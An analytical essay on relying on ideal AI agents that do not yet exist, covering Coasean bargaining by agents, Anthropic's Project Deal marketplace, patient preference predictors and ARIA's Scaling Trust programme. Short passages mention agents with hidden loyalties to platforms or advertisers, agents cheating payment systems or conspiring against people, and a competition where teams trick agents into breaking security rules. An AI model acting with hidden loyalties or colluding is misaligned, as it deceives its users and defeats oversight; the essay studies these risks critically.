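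Suppose a nurse who works nights needs to sleep in the morning, when her neighbour likes to use his leaf blower. Quiet is worth £10 to her, and waiting until the afternoon would cost him £4. If he has a right to make noise, she can pay him £7 to wait. If she has a right to quiet, he won't offer enough to change her mind, so he waits anyway. The morning is quiet in both cases, but the nurse is £7 poorer in the first. If he has the right to make noise and arranging the deal would take more than £6 worth of their time, which economists call a transaction cost, there is no deal and she doesn't sleep. Krier thinks that transaction costs are the main reason societies rely on crude general rules, and that AI agents could nearly eliminate these costs.

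He imagines a delivery lorry whose route takes it past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a higher price for driving down the street, and the lorry's agent either pays or picks another route. A neighbour in labour could go through for nothing. For this to work, the agents have to do quite a lot:

- They handle for pennies what might cost $10,000 in legal fees today.
- They learn a person's preferences in detail through many conversations, and keep up as these change.
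- They negotiate with millions of other agents in real time without giving away sensitive information.
- They serve their users loyally, within the law and the provider's terms.
- They check that people keep their agreements, with help from automated escrow, reputation systems and ultimately the courts.

Krier says the agent's model of its user would be "never perfect", and that no one will solve alignment once and for all. So showing that an ideal tool is impossible is not enough to refute him. His argument depends on how large the agents' errors are compared with the gains from their deals.

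One difficulty with Krier's proposal is that it lets people bargain over small gains, which smaller errors can wipe out. People bargain only over large gains when bargaining costs hundreds of pounds, but when it costs pennies they can also bargain over a £6 gain from a quiet morning. If the nurse's agent thinks that quiet is worth only £3 to her, it won't make the deal. But the failed deal costs her and her neighbour only £6 between them, and over hundreds of small deals such losses may be much smaller than the gains.

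In a large group, random errors mostly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. Krier describes 10,000 residents whose agents instantly agree on a joint price for a factory's extra pollution. If each agent is typically wrong by £30, in a random direction, the total is typically wrong by £30 × √10,000 = £3,000, or 30p per resident. If every agent overstates by £30, the total is £300,000 too high, and a worthwhile deal may fail. The second case is quite possible, because Krier expects many agents to be built on a few underlying models, and simulations of individuals already make systematic errors.

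Unanimous agreement is even harder. In another of his examples, a developer has to find a price that every homeowner in the neighbourhood would accept. If there are 100 homeowners and each one's agent has a 99% chance of representing them correctly, the chance that all 100 agents do so is only 37%. One agent that sets its owner's price far too high could block the building.

### Better agents and hidden loyalties

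Some critics worry more about inequality between agents than about agents' mistakes. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whose bots will be better when buyers' bots negotiate with sellers'. If better bots get better prices, people may enter an arms race that favours those with more computing power, data and skill. Much of their spending would improve their bargaining position without producing anything people want.

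Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours, and that governments or charities could give poorer people vouchers for agents. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he guessed that extra capability would bring diminishing returns, and that people with weaker agents would still be better off than people with none. The comparison with phones is weak, though, because your phone doesn't usually compete against the phone of the person you are calling. Vouchers could guarantee everyone a decent agent, but they wouldn't stop the rich from buying a better one.

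A reader commenting on the essay at its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, adds that a sufficiently powerful agent might cheat the payment system itself. Krier's escrow and courts deal with people who refuse to pay, but may not stop an agent from doing this. Researchers have only begun to study agents that write their own agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for self-interested agents that bargain with each other, and describes contracts that such agents negotiate and carry out themselves as largely unexplored.

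An agent may also work for somebody other than its user. Stocker and Lehr describe "shadow principals", such as the developer, the platform or an advertiser, who influence an agent while its user believes that she alone controls it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, compare an agent provided by a platform to the shoes you borrow at a bowling alley. Such an agent is convenient and works well on that platform, but may steer you towards whatever the platform wants to sell. An agent you bring yourself is likely to be more loyal, but platforms may slow it down or lock it out.

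Krier expects competition to solve most of this, because people who can switch agents very easily will quickly identify and abandon the disloyal ones. But a user can abandon a disloyal agent only if she notices something is wrong. Suppose Maria's agent finds her a bicycle for £90 when a loyal one would have found the same model for £80. She knows she paid less than her limit, so she may well be pleased.

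### When loyal agents hide the truth

Loyalty causes a different problem, because an agent that knows its user perfectly may have good reason to conceal what it knows. When both agents are perfect and honest, Joan and Maria trade at £90. If Joan's agent claims that her minimum is £95 rather than £80, the price rises to £97.50. If Maria's agent claims that she will pay at most £85, the price falls to £82.50. But if both agents bluff, Joan's stated minimum is above Maria's stated maximum, so there is no trade and the women lose the same £20 as when only one agent was perfect.

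In a standard bargaining model, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a buyer and seller take turns making offers, and they agree immediately if each knows what the item is worth to the other. But Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no set of rules can secure every worthwhile trade if those valuations are private, both sides can walk away, and nobody outside subsidises the deal. Cleverer agents would still have this problem, because they would still have an incentive to bluff.

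Krier discusses this mainly using the example of homeowners who demand absurd sums. He suggests that they form a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and the software turns these into one offer to the developer. He argues that they then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating might make the deal fail and wouldn't raise anyone's payment.

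Whether he is right depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £50,000, the developer would pay each of them up to £70,000, and the club asks for the highest of the three minimums. The third homeowner gets £50,000 if he is honest and £65,000 if he claims to need £65,000, so he gains by exaggerating as long as he claims no more than £70,000. If the developer names a price first and the homeowners can only accept or refuse, none of them gains by lying. But the developer might name too low a price, and then a worthwhile building doesn't go up.

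Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim. At 1% a year, someone who says a house is worth £10 million to them would pay £100,000 annually, which should discourage most bluffing. But the tax would also punish a widow who truly wouldn't leave her home for £10 million.

### Cheap bargaining has costs too

Some obstacles to bargaining are useful. Another reader of Krier's essay points out that effort can show how much somebody wants something, and that employers now receive floods of customised CVs because AI has made them easy to write. Shahidi and colleagues discuss the same problem and expect platforms to respond with new charges, such as a fee for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for visits. So agents may remove some transaction costs, and platforms may then deliberately bring others back.

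In other cases, transaction costs were never the main obstacle. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI. Each company that automates reduces demand for the others' products, but automating still pays whatever the others do. The paper argues that free negotiation wouldn't help, because every company would be tempted to break an agreement to hold back. It notes that Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved. Even if Krier's coalitions could form in a nanosecond, they would last only if their members wanted to stay.

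*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) surveys more encouraging research on imperfect agents, which have to learn what each outcome is worth to them as they go. Coase's argument is easiest to apply to people who already know this. Without property rights, agents that are still learning may never reach the best outcome, but a suitable system of payments between them restores a version of Coase's result. This supports Krier's view that agents can start with incomplete knowledge, provided somebody has settled who owns what.

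Krier leaves that question to existing law and democratic politics, and in the interview he suggests keeping an ordinary 11 p.m. noise curfew as the starting point. You would pay your neighbour to be quiet before eleven, and he would pay you to let him be noisy after that. He admits that such starting points affect who ends up richer. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the money now.

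### Selling is easier than buying

Shahidi and colleagues, who are economists, share Krier's interest in lower transaction costs but promise much less. They argue that people will use agents to make better decisions, or to make similar or slightly worse ones with far less effort. An imperfect agent can therefore be worth having. But they warn that each person may have good reason to adopt an agent even if everyone ends up worse off as a result, and they leave the overall effect on welfare as a question for research.

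They are more specific about where imperfect agents should work. An agent can misunderstand its user because she can't put all her preferences into words, or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what she does say. Both problems are worse when she cares about many things at once. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours, the light and a dozen other things, and small errors about each can lead to the wrong house. Krier seems to have a similar intuition, since he says in the interview that he would let an agent sell his records but not buy them.

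Shahidi and colleagues also think that agents should learn when to act and when to ask, which suits an imperfect tool particularly well. A house-buying agent that is only 80% sure about the garden can arrange a viewing instead of making an offer. But asking gives up some of the speed that Krier's proposal depends on, because agents that keep asking their users for advice can't negotiate thousands of deals a day.

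### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried out a small market of this kind, in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting anyone.

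Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets counted, an all-Opus one, and participants learned which it was after answering a survey. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

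The markets that mixed the two models show what a better agent is worth:

| Outcome | Advantage of having Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

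The average item cost about $20, so these price differences are fairly large. One seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This counts against the idea that users will quickly abandon poor agents, especially as these people could compare the results of all four markets, while a real customer would see only one.

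That comparison is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, though. Even if 70% of people really preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. Haiku was also just a weaker agent, and people might react differently to a disloyal one that had been working for an advertiser. Some participants may reasonably not have cared about two or three dollars.

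Other features of the experiment probably made the agents look good. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they were trading with colleagues using money the company gave them. Most were selling things they no longer wanted, so they may have been glad to get anything. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive, and no businesses tried to manipulate the agents. It also didn't run a market in which people bargained for themselves, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents did better than their users would have. Still, 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

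One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had modelled his taste very well but had no information about what he owned. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books. They traded well, but the paper suggests that the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer interviews might help.

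They wouldn't help with Krier's harder cases. The buyer and seller of the folding bicycle were the only people with much at stake, and either could have refused the deal. Residents near a factory can't avoid its smoke so easily, and a market in second-hand goods can't show whether 10,000 agents would agree on a price for it.

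## What goes wrong when decisions rest on a tool that does not exist

Nobody knows whether 10,000 agents could agree on a price for a factory's smoke. A council that scrapped its pollution limits today because it expected agents to bargain over pollution soon would be taking a large risk with its residents' health. People rarely propose this openly. More often, a careless sentence or a vivid example leads them to rely on a tool that does not exist. People also make the opposite mistake of failing to prepare for a tool because nobody has built it.

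### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises sentences that begin with something that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. He found them throughout the debate about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). In one of his examples, if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is true, but it can be shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts research into immortality is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

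Suppose the hospital manager reads this in a consultant's report: "If AI agents can represent every nurse faithfully, then the hospital should stop paying for elected staff representatives." The consultant is telling the manager to cut the representatives from this year's budget, even though the hospital doesn't have such agents. The defensible claim is that if the hospital ever had them, and could tell that they were faithful, it would have to ask whether it still needed the representatives, and the answer might be yes.

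Nordmann proposes going back to the first half of the sentence and looking at what would make it true. He thinks people did this with global warming. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it instead of calling for an ethics of life under water.

People can also forget the "if" when they extend a trend. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. The devices handled 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Forty bits is about five letters, so speech at 150 five-letter words a minute would need about 6,000 bits. By 2020, the devices would reach about 170 bits a minute if they gained the same number of bits every year, or about 1.4 million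 if their speed kept multiplying at the same rate. Two measurements aren't enough to know which to expect.

Nordmann also argues that ethical attention is scarce. While ethicists discussed mind-reading machines, they gave less attention to deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to treat tremors and depression but can also alter a patient's mood. Similarly, a hospital committee that spends a year debating perfect representatives has less time for the chatbots its nurses already use, which remember the nurses and sometimes flatter them.

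He doesn't object to improbable scenarios as such. Philosophers can learn from an evil demon or a brain in a vat without believing in either. His position allows every use of a stipulation that doesn't require the tool to exist, but the consultant's sentence does require it to exist.

### Arguments from mere possibility

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments that rest only on what an action could lead to. Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, he should listen to someone who warns that it could be loaded, even though there is no reason to think it is. But almost any action could conceivably lead to a war or prevent one, so anyone can produce such arguments without limit, and people tend to notice the possibilities that suit them.

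Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. The test of alternative causes is whether the result is just as plausible without the action.

The consultant's sentence fails both tests. Replacing the staff representatives with AI agents could give every nurse a faithful voice. But agents that know the lowest pay each nurse would accept could also leak it to the hospital, and nothing in the sentence makes a leak less plausible. Nurses might also get a better voice without agents, for example if their representatives had more time and training. Hansson makes the same point about the hope that nanotechnology will make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Biotechnology might do so instead, so the hope may justify research in general but doesn't favour nanotechnology. The pistol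 argument passes both tests, because pulling the trigger could not bring a comparable benefit and the visitor won't shoot himself if he puts the pistol down.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculative ethics against Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would have to progress without ethical guidance. She thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, however speculative it is. She also argued that an unlikely event can be bad enough to be worth preparing for, and gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would destroy the earth.

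In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020), Hansson quotes this passage and replies that particles from space constantly hit the earth with at least as much energy as those in the collider. This is in effect his test of alternative causes, since if such collisions could destroy the earth, they would do so without the collider. He treats the claim that the MMR vaccine could cause autism in a similar way. Studies have found no more autism among vaccinated children than among others, and without a plausible mechanism, it is equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism.

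Hansson's reply about the collider is convincing, but physicists could give it only because somebody had taken the fear seriously enough to check. Roache is therefore right that a possibility can deserve attention before anyone knows how likely it is. By Roache's standard, the manager could consider what nurses would gain or lose if agents replaced their representatives. That standard would hardly justify dismissing the representatives, because the loss would be immediate and the agents might never come.

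### The ticking bomb

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about another imagined case that people use to support real decisions. The police have caught a man who has hidden a bomb in a city, and he refuses to tell them where it is. Most people who hear the story feel that the police may torture him. The story stipulates a good deal:

- The bomb exists and will soon kill many people.
- The prisoner knows where it is.
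- The police are certain that he knows.
- Torture will make him tell the truth in time.
- Nothing else will.
- The police will do this once, with no effect on what they do later.

In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue conceded that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". In a later essay, *Torture in Dreamland*, he argued that interrogators who can reliably make a prisoner talk within hours need training and practice. A government that wants to be ready for the one case in the story therefore has to maintain an organisation of torturers for years. The story leaves out this organisation, which will torture other prisoners too.

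David Luban, a legal philosopher, objected in 2005 that the story weighs one guilty man's pain against many innocent lives, whereas real interrogators have to weigh pain that is certain against information they may never get. The prisoner may know nothing, or only one of fifty prisoners may know something. Luban also argues that policymakers are choosing a practice, with its own trainers, doctors and legal advisers, and that such practices tend to spread.

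The best reply is that nobody is ever certain, yet we let people act on good evidence when lives are at stake. A police officer may shoot someone who appears to be about to kill a hostage. If enough lives depend on it, a high probability might justify torture too, and cases like the story do occur. In Frankfurt in 2002, a senior police officer had a suspect threatened with severe pain unless he revealed where he was holding a kidnapped eleven-year-old boy. The officer had the right man, and the threat quickly made him talk, but the boy was already dead.

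This reply has some force against people who think torture is wrong in every possible case, since their claim has to cover imagined cases too. But it doesn't show that a government should authorise torture. That depends on how often officials would be mistaken and how far the practice would spread, and the story fixes both in advance. A society can also excuse someone in an extreme case without changing its rules. A German court, for example, convicted the Frankfurt officer but gave him only a suspended fine.

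An ideal tool can lead to the same mistake. A nurse, for example, might be climbing a remote mountain, where nobody can reach her, on the last day she can resign without losing her bonus. If her tool could determine with certainty that she wants to resign, most people would probably let it send the letter, but it doesn't follow that the hospital should accept resignations from tools.

Suppose 1,000 nurses have real tools, and five of the nurses want to resign this month. The tools correctly identify all five and send their resignation letters. But they also misclassify 1% of the other 995, and send letters for about ten nurses who don't want to resign. The tools are right about 99% of the nurses, yet about two thirds of the letters the hospital receives are mistakes.

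### Choosing for an unconscious patient

Sometimes a person cannot say what she wants. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

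Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Engineers would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts and answers to medical questionnaires. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would instead use surveys to estimate what people of similar age and background tend to want.

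Their subtitle calls the P4 "technically feasible and ethically desirable". In support, they cite a model trained on the publications of three of the paper's authors, which seemed to pick up their style and reasoning, and another that gave convincing answers in the manner of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. But they acknowledge that these models imitate how people write and argue, and that as far as they know nobody had built or tested a P4. This evidence suggests that engineers could build a system that answers questions in S's voice, but it does very little to show whether the answers would be right.

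Earp and colleagues set a low standard for accuracy. They write that when it's unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives predict a patient's choice only slightly better than chance, so a P4 would be useful if it did somewhat better. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, which they cite, put relatives' overall accuracy at 68%. Suppose that 70% of people would refuse tube feeding in S's condition. A program that always answers "refuse" would beat the relatives without using any information about S. A P4 should also have to beat that program, because otherwise there is no evidence that the personal material helps.

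Critics of the earlier predictor argued that respecting S means deciding for her reasons, which a survey of other people can't provide. Others pointed out that patients may care who makes the decision as well as what it is. The P4 is meant to meet both objections by using S's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* still objects to the P4, and proposes a different AI-based predictor. If S wrote clearly about tube feeding, her doctors can read what she wrote, and if she never mentioned it, the model has to guess from emails about other things. This simple dilemma leaves out a third case, in which a model could find relevant remarks scattered over thousands of messages that no doctor has time to read.

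S may also have had no preference. At 26 she may never have thought about tube feeding, and if people construct their preferences when they need them, there may be no fact for the P4 to predict. Even a correct prediction wouldn't settle what should be done. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should act on it. A family might reasonably accept the prediction and still doubt that they should act on it.

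*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* gives the strongest reason to keep trying. In many of these cases no treatment is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. At present, distressed relatives often have to guess what the patient would choose, knowing that a life may depend on it.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients* reviews the published reasons for and against such predictors. No one seems to have tested a P4 directly against patients' own choices yet. The nearest evidence comes from Park and colleagues' simulations, which predicted people's social and political attitudes fairly well but not their choices about money.

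Researchers could run a first test without much difficulty by asking healthy volunteers which treatments they would want, then comparing the answers with predictions from a P4, from the volunteers' relatives and from the majority's choice. About 650 independent decisions per method would usually be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 75% from one of 68%. Volunteers may not know what they would want in S's condition, but a P4 that failed even this test would be hard to defend.

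Earp and colleagues mainly recommend developing the P4, which is reasonable for an untested idea. The danger is that people will act as though the work had already succeeded. Someone who puts off writing down her wishes because she expects a P4 to infer them soon is already relying on it. If she has an accident next year, her family will have neither her written wishes nor a P4.

### "That wasn't real alignment"

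Evidence can't count against a tool if its supporters change the description after every failure. In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti accuses many people in AI of doing this. He says that if you ask them what will happen to democracy once governments no longer need human labour, they answer that an aligned AI would take care of it, and if you describe how this could go wrong, they answer that the AI in your story isn't really aligned. Borretti compares this to claiming that the right dictator would solve every political problem and always choose the right successor.

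People can give the same answer about an ideal personalised tool, because it meets all five requirements by definition. Suppose the manager asks a supplier whether the tool might pressure nurses into extra shifts. "No," he replies, "because then it wouldn't be faithful." His answer is true of the ideal tool, but she still doesn't know whether the tool he is selling might pressure nurses.

Borretti goes too far when he takes this as a sign that the idea of an aligned superintelligence is incoherent. The problem is using the definition as if it were a test result, not the idea itself. A safe bridge is by definition one that doesn't collapse under normal traffic, and that idea is coherent. Engineers can state in advance what load a bridge has to carry and then find out whether it does.

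People make the reverse mistake when they treat any bad outcome as proof of misalignment. To avoid this, Großmann would judge an action by what people could have known when they took it, as in negligence law.

The manager can apply this before a trial begins. She and the supplier might agree that the tool fails if it sends any letter the nurse hasn't approved, or if nurses reverse more than five of its first hundred decisions within a fortnight. If the tool breaks either rule, the supplier has to refund her, even if he says that it wasn't really aligned.

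A related charge is that people put off other measures while they wait for researchers to solve alignment. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI and wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment. He objects that this position treats alignment as something researchers can finish once and for all.

His objection is reasonable, but the charge of delay doesn't fit the institute very well. Stopping AI development is itself a drastic political measure, and it would be in force while there was no solution. The charge fits people who keep deploying AI systems and expect a future method to deal with the harm.

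People who wait for an ideal tool go without the benefits of simpler ones, even if the ideal tool arrives on time. Suppose a simple board for swapping shifts would save the ward 20 hours of staff time a month, but the manager doesn't put one up because she expects ideal tools to make it obsolete in three years. Even if she is right, the ward will have lost 720 hours of staff time by then.

### Ignoring a tool because nobody has built it

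Critics of speculation can be just as careless. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone whose picture of 2050 left out human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann compared this argument to creationists demanding that biologists prove them wrong. The comparison is partly fair, since two outcomes aren't equally likely just because nobody can rule out either. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI, and the progress of AI since then has made this look like good advice.

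Even the workshop's forecast about brain signals has held up better than its arithmetic, though the forecast was still wrong. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly let her produce 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. The device interprets attempts to speak, which is much easier than reading thoughts. But someone who had ignored these devices because the extrapolation was poor would have been badly prepared for them.

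David Collingridge explained in 1980 why it is hard to choose when to act on a new technology. At first, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is expensive. If hospitals wait until every nurse has a personal agent before deciding who may read its records, suppliers will probably have already made that decision.

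The debate about patient preferences shows that discussing a tool can be useful before anyone builds it. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of a predictor goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, before AI was in wide use. Critics therefore had years to explain what was wrong with relying on surveys of other people. When language models made a more personal version conceivable, Earp and colleagues could design their proposal around those objections.

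In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) warn that holding all bioethics to the same standards of impact may wrongly restrict speculative work. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

A weaker argument is that people once thought telephones and aeroplanes were impossible, so we should treat most imagined technologies as reasonable until someone proves otherwise. Hansson quotes two writers on nanotechnology who recommend this. Their examples include only technologies that arrived and omit the many that people confidently expected and never got.

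Preparing is easier to justify when it takes little effort and people can undo it. Hansson describes how biologists voluntarily put off some experiments with modified DNA in July 1974 because nobody knew how dangerous they were. By February 1975 they had agreed on safeguards, and the experiments resumed. He contrasts this with the early 1980s, when many countries banned men who have sex with men from donating blood for life, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests have made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote in 2020.

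The hospital could prepare for personal agents by having, say, ten members of staff spend three hours each drafting rules on who may read an agent's records and when the agent may sign something. This would take 30 hours in total. If there is a 5% chance that agents arrive within a few years, and the rules would then prevent 2,000 hours of disputes, the expected saving is 100 hours. If agents don't arrive, the hospital can discard the rules. But a 5% chance is far too low to justify the consultant's advice to stop paying for staff representatives.

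### What a research grant commits a funder to

The manager could also take an unbuilt tool seriously by paying for research. In ARIA's programme thesis *Scaling Trust* (2026), Obadia and Nicola Greco envision AI agents as our faithful representatives. Some of their language would bother Nordmann. They write that AI "is collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements, but their examples mostly describe what agents might do later.

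Their research plan depends much less on the vision. They say faithful agents would need alignment with their users' preferences, enough intelligence for the task, and the ability to coordinate with others who have different aims. They leave the first two to the AI industry and fund the third, because they think researchers can make progress on it "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". One example is a lender that can prove it has deleted your financial history after deciding on a loan. Such proof would be useful even if no AI ever understood what you value.

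The plan therefore won't show whether agents can be faithful. It divides an agent's work into finding out what the user requires, negotiating, choosing a secure way to carry out the deal, and reporting back. ARIA expects to focus mostly on negotiation and security, and less on the other two parts, which are closer to learning and showing, the first and last of the five requirements for an ideal tool.

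ARIA also plans an Arena, a public competition with cash prizes. Each agent receives a task and a set of security rules, and scores points for completing the task and keeping to the rules. Other teams can enter solely to trick agents into breaking their rules. This is a good test of whether an agent leaks secrets under attack. But the organisers supply the task, so an agent could win without working out whether to follow what its user wanted on Sunday or what they wanted on Thursday.

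ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered renewable grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months, so ARIA's commitment to each team is limited in amount and duration. A failed project can also be worth the money, because a single impossibility result can rule out a whole class of designs, as Obadia and Greco point out.

Funding isn't neutral, though. Nordmann thinks the visions behind current research deserve scrutiny because people are already spending money on them. ARIA hopes that by the end of the programme people will be able to use its tools without regular human intervention and companies will have started to adopt them. Obadia and Greco acknowledge that early agents may leak private information, and that agents skilled in cryptography might conspire against people. They also mention researchers who would prefer AI that gives advice but can't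 act, but reply that AI agents are coming and will need secure infrastructure. A funder that pays for this infrastructure makes their prediction more likely to come true.

Still, relying on the agents would be a much larger step than funding them. Suppose a £3 million grant has a 5% chance of producing a system worth £100 million. The expected benefit is £5 million, so the grant is worth making even though it will probably fail. The thesis borrows Krier's example of a lorry whose agent pays to use a residential street, and suggests that such deals could replace council bans on traffic. If a council reopened its closed streets on the same odds, there would be a 95% chance that residents would breathe the fumes and have no agents to charge for them. The council would do better to keep the closures and, once the agents exist, let them bargain over one street for three months.
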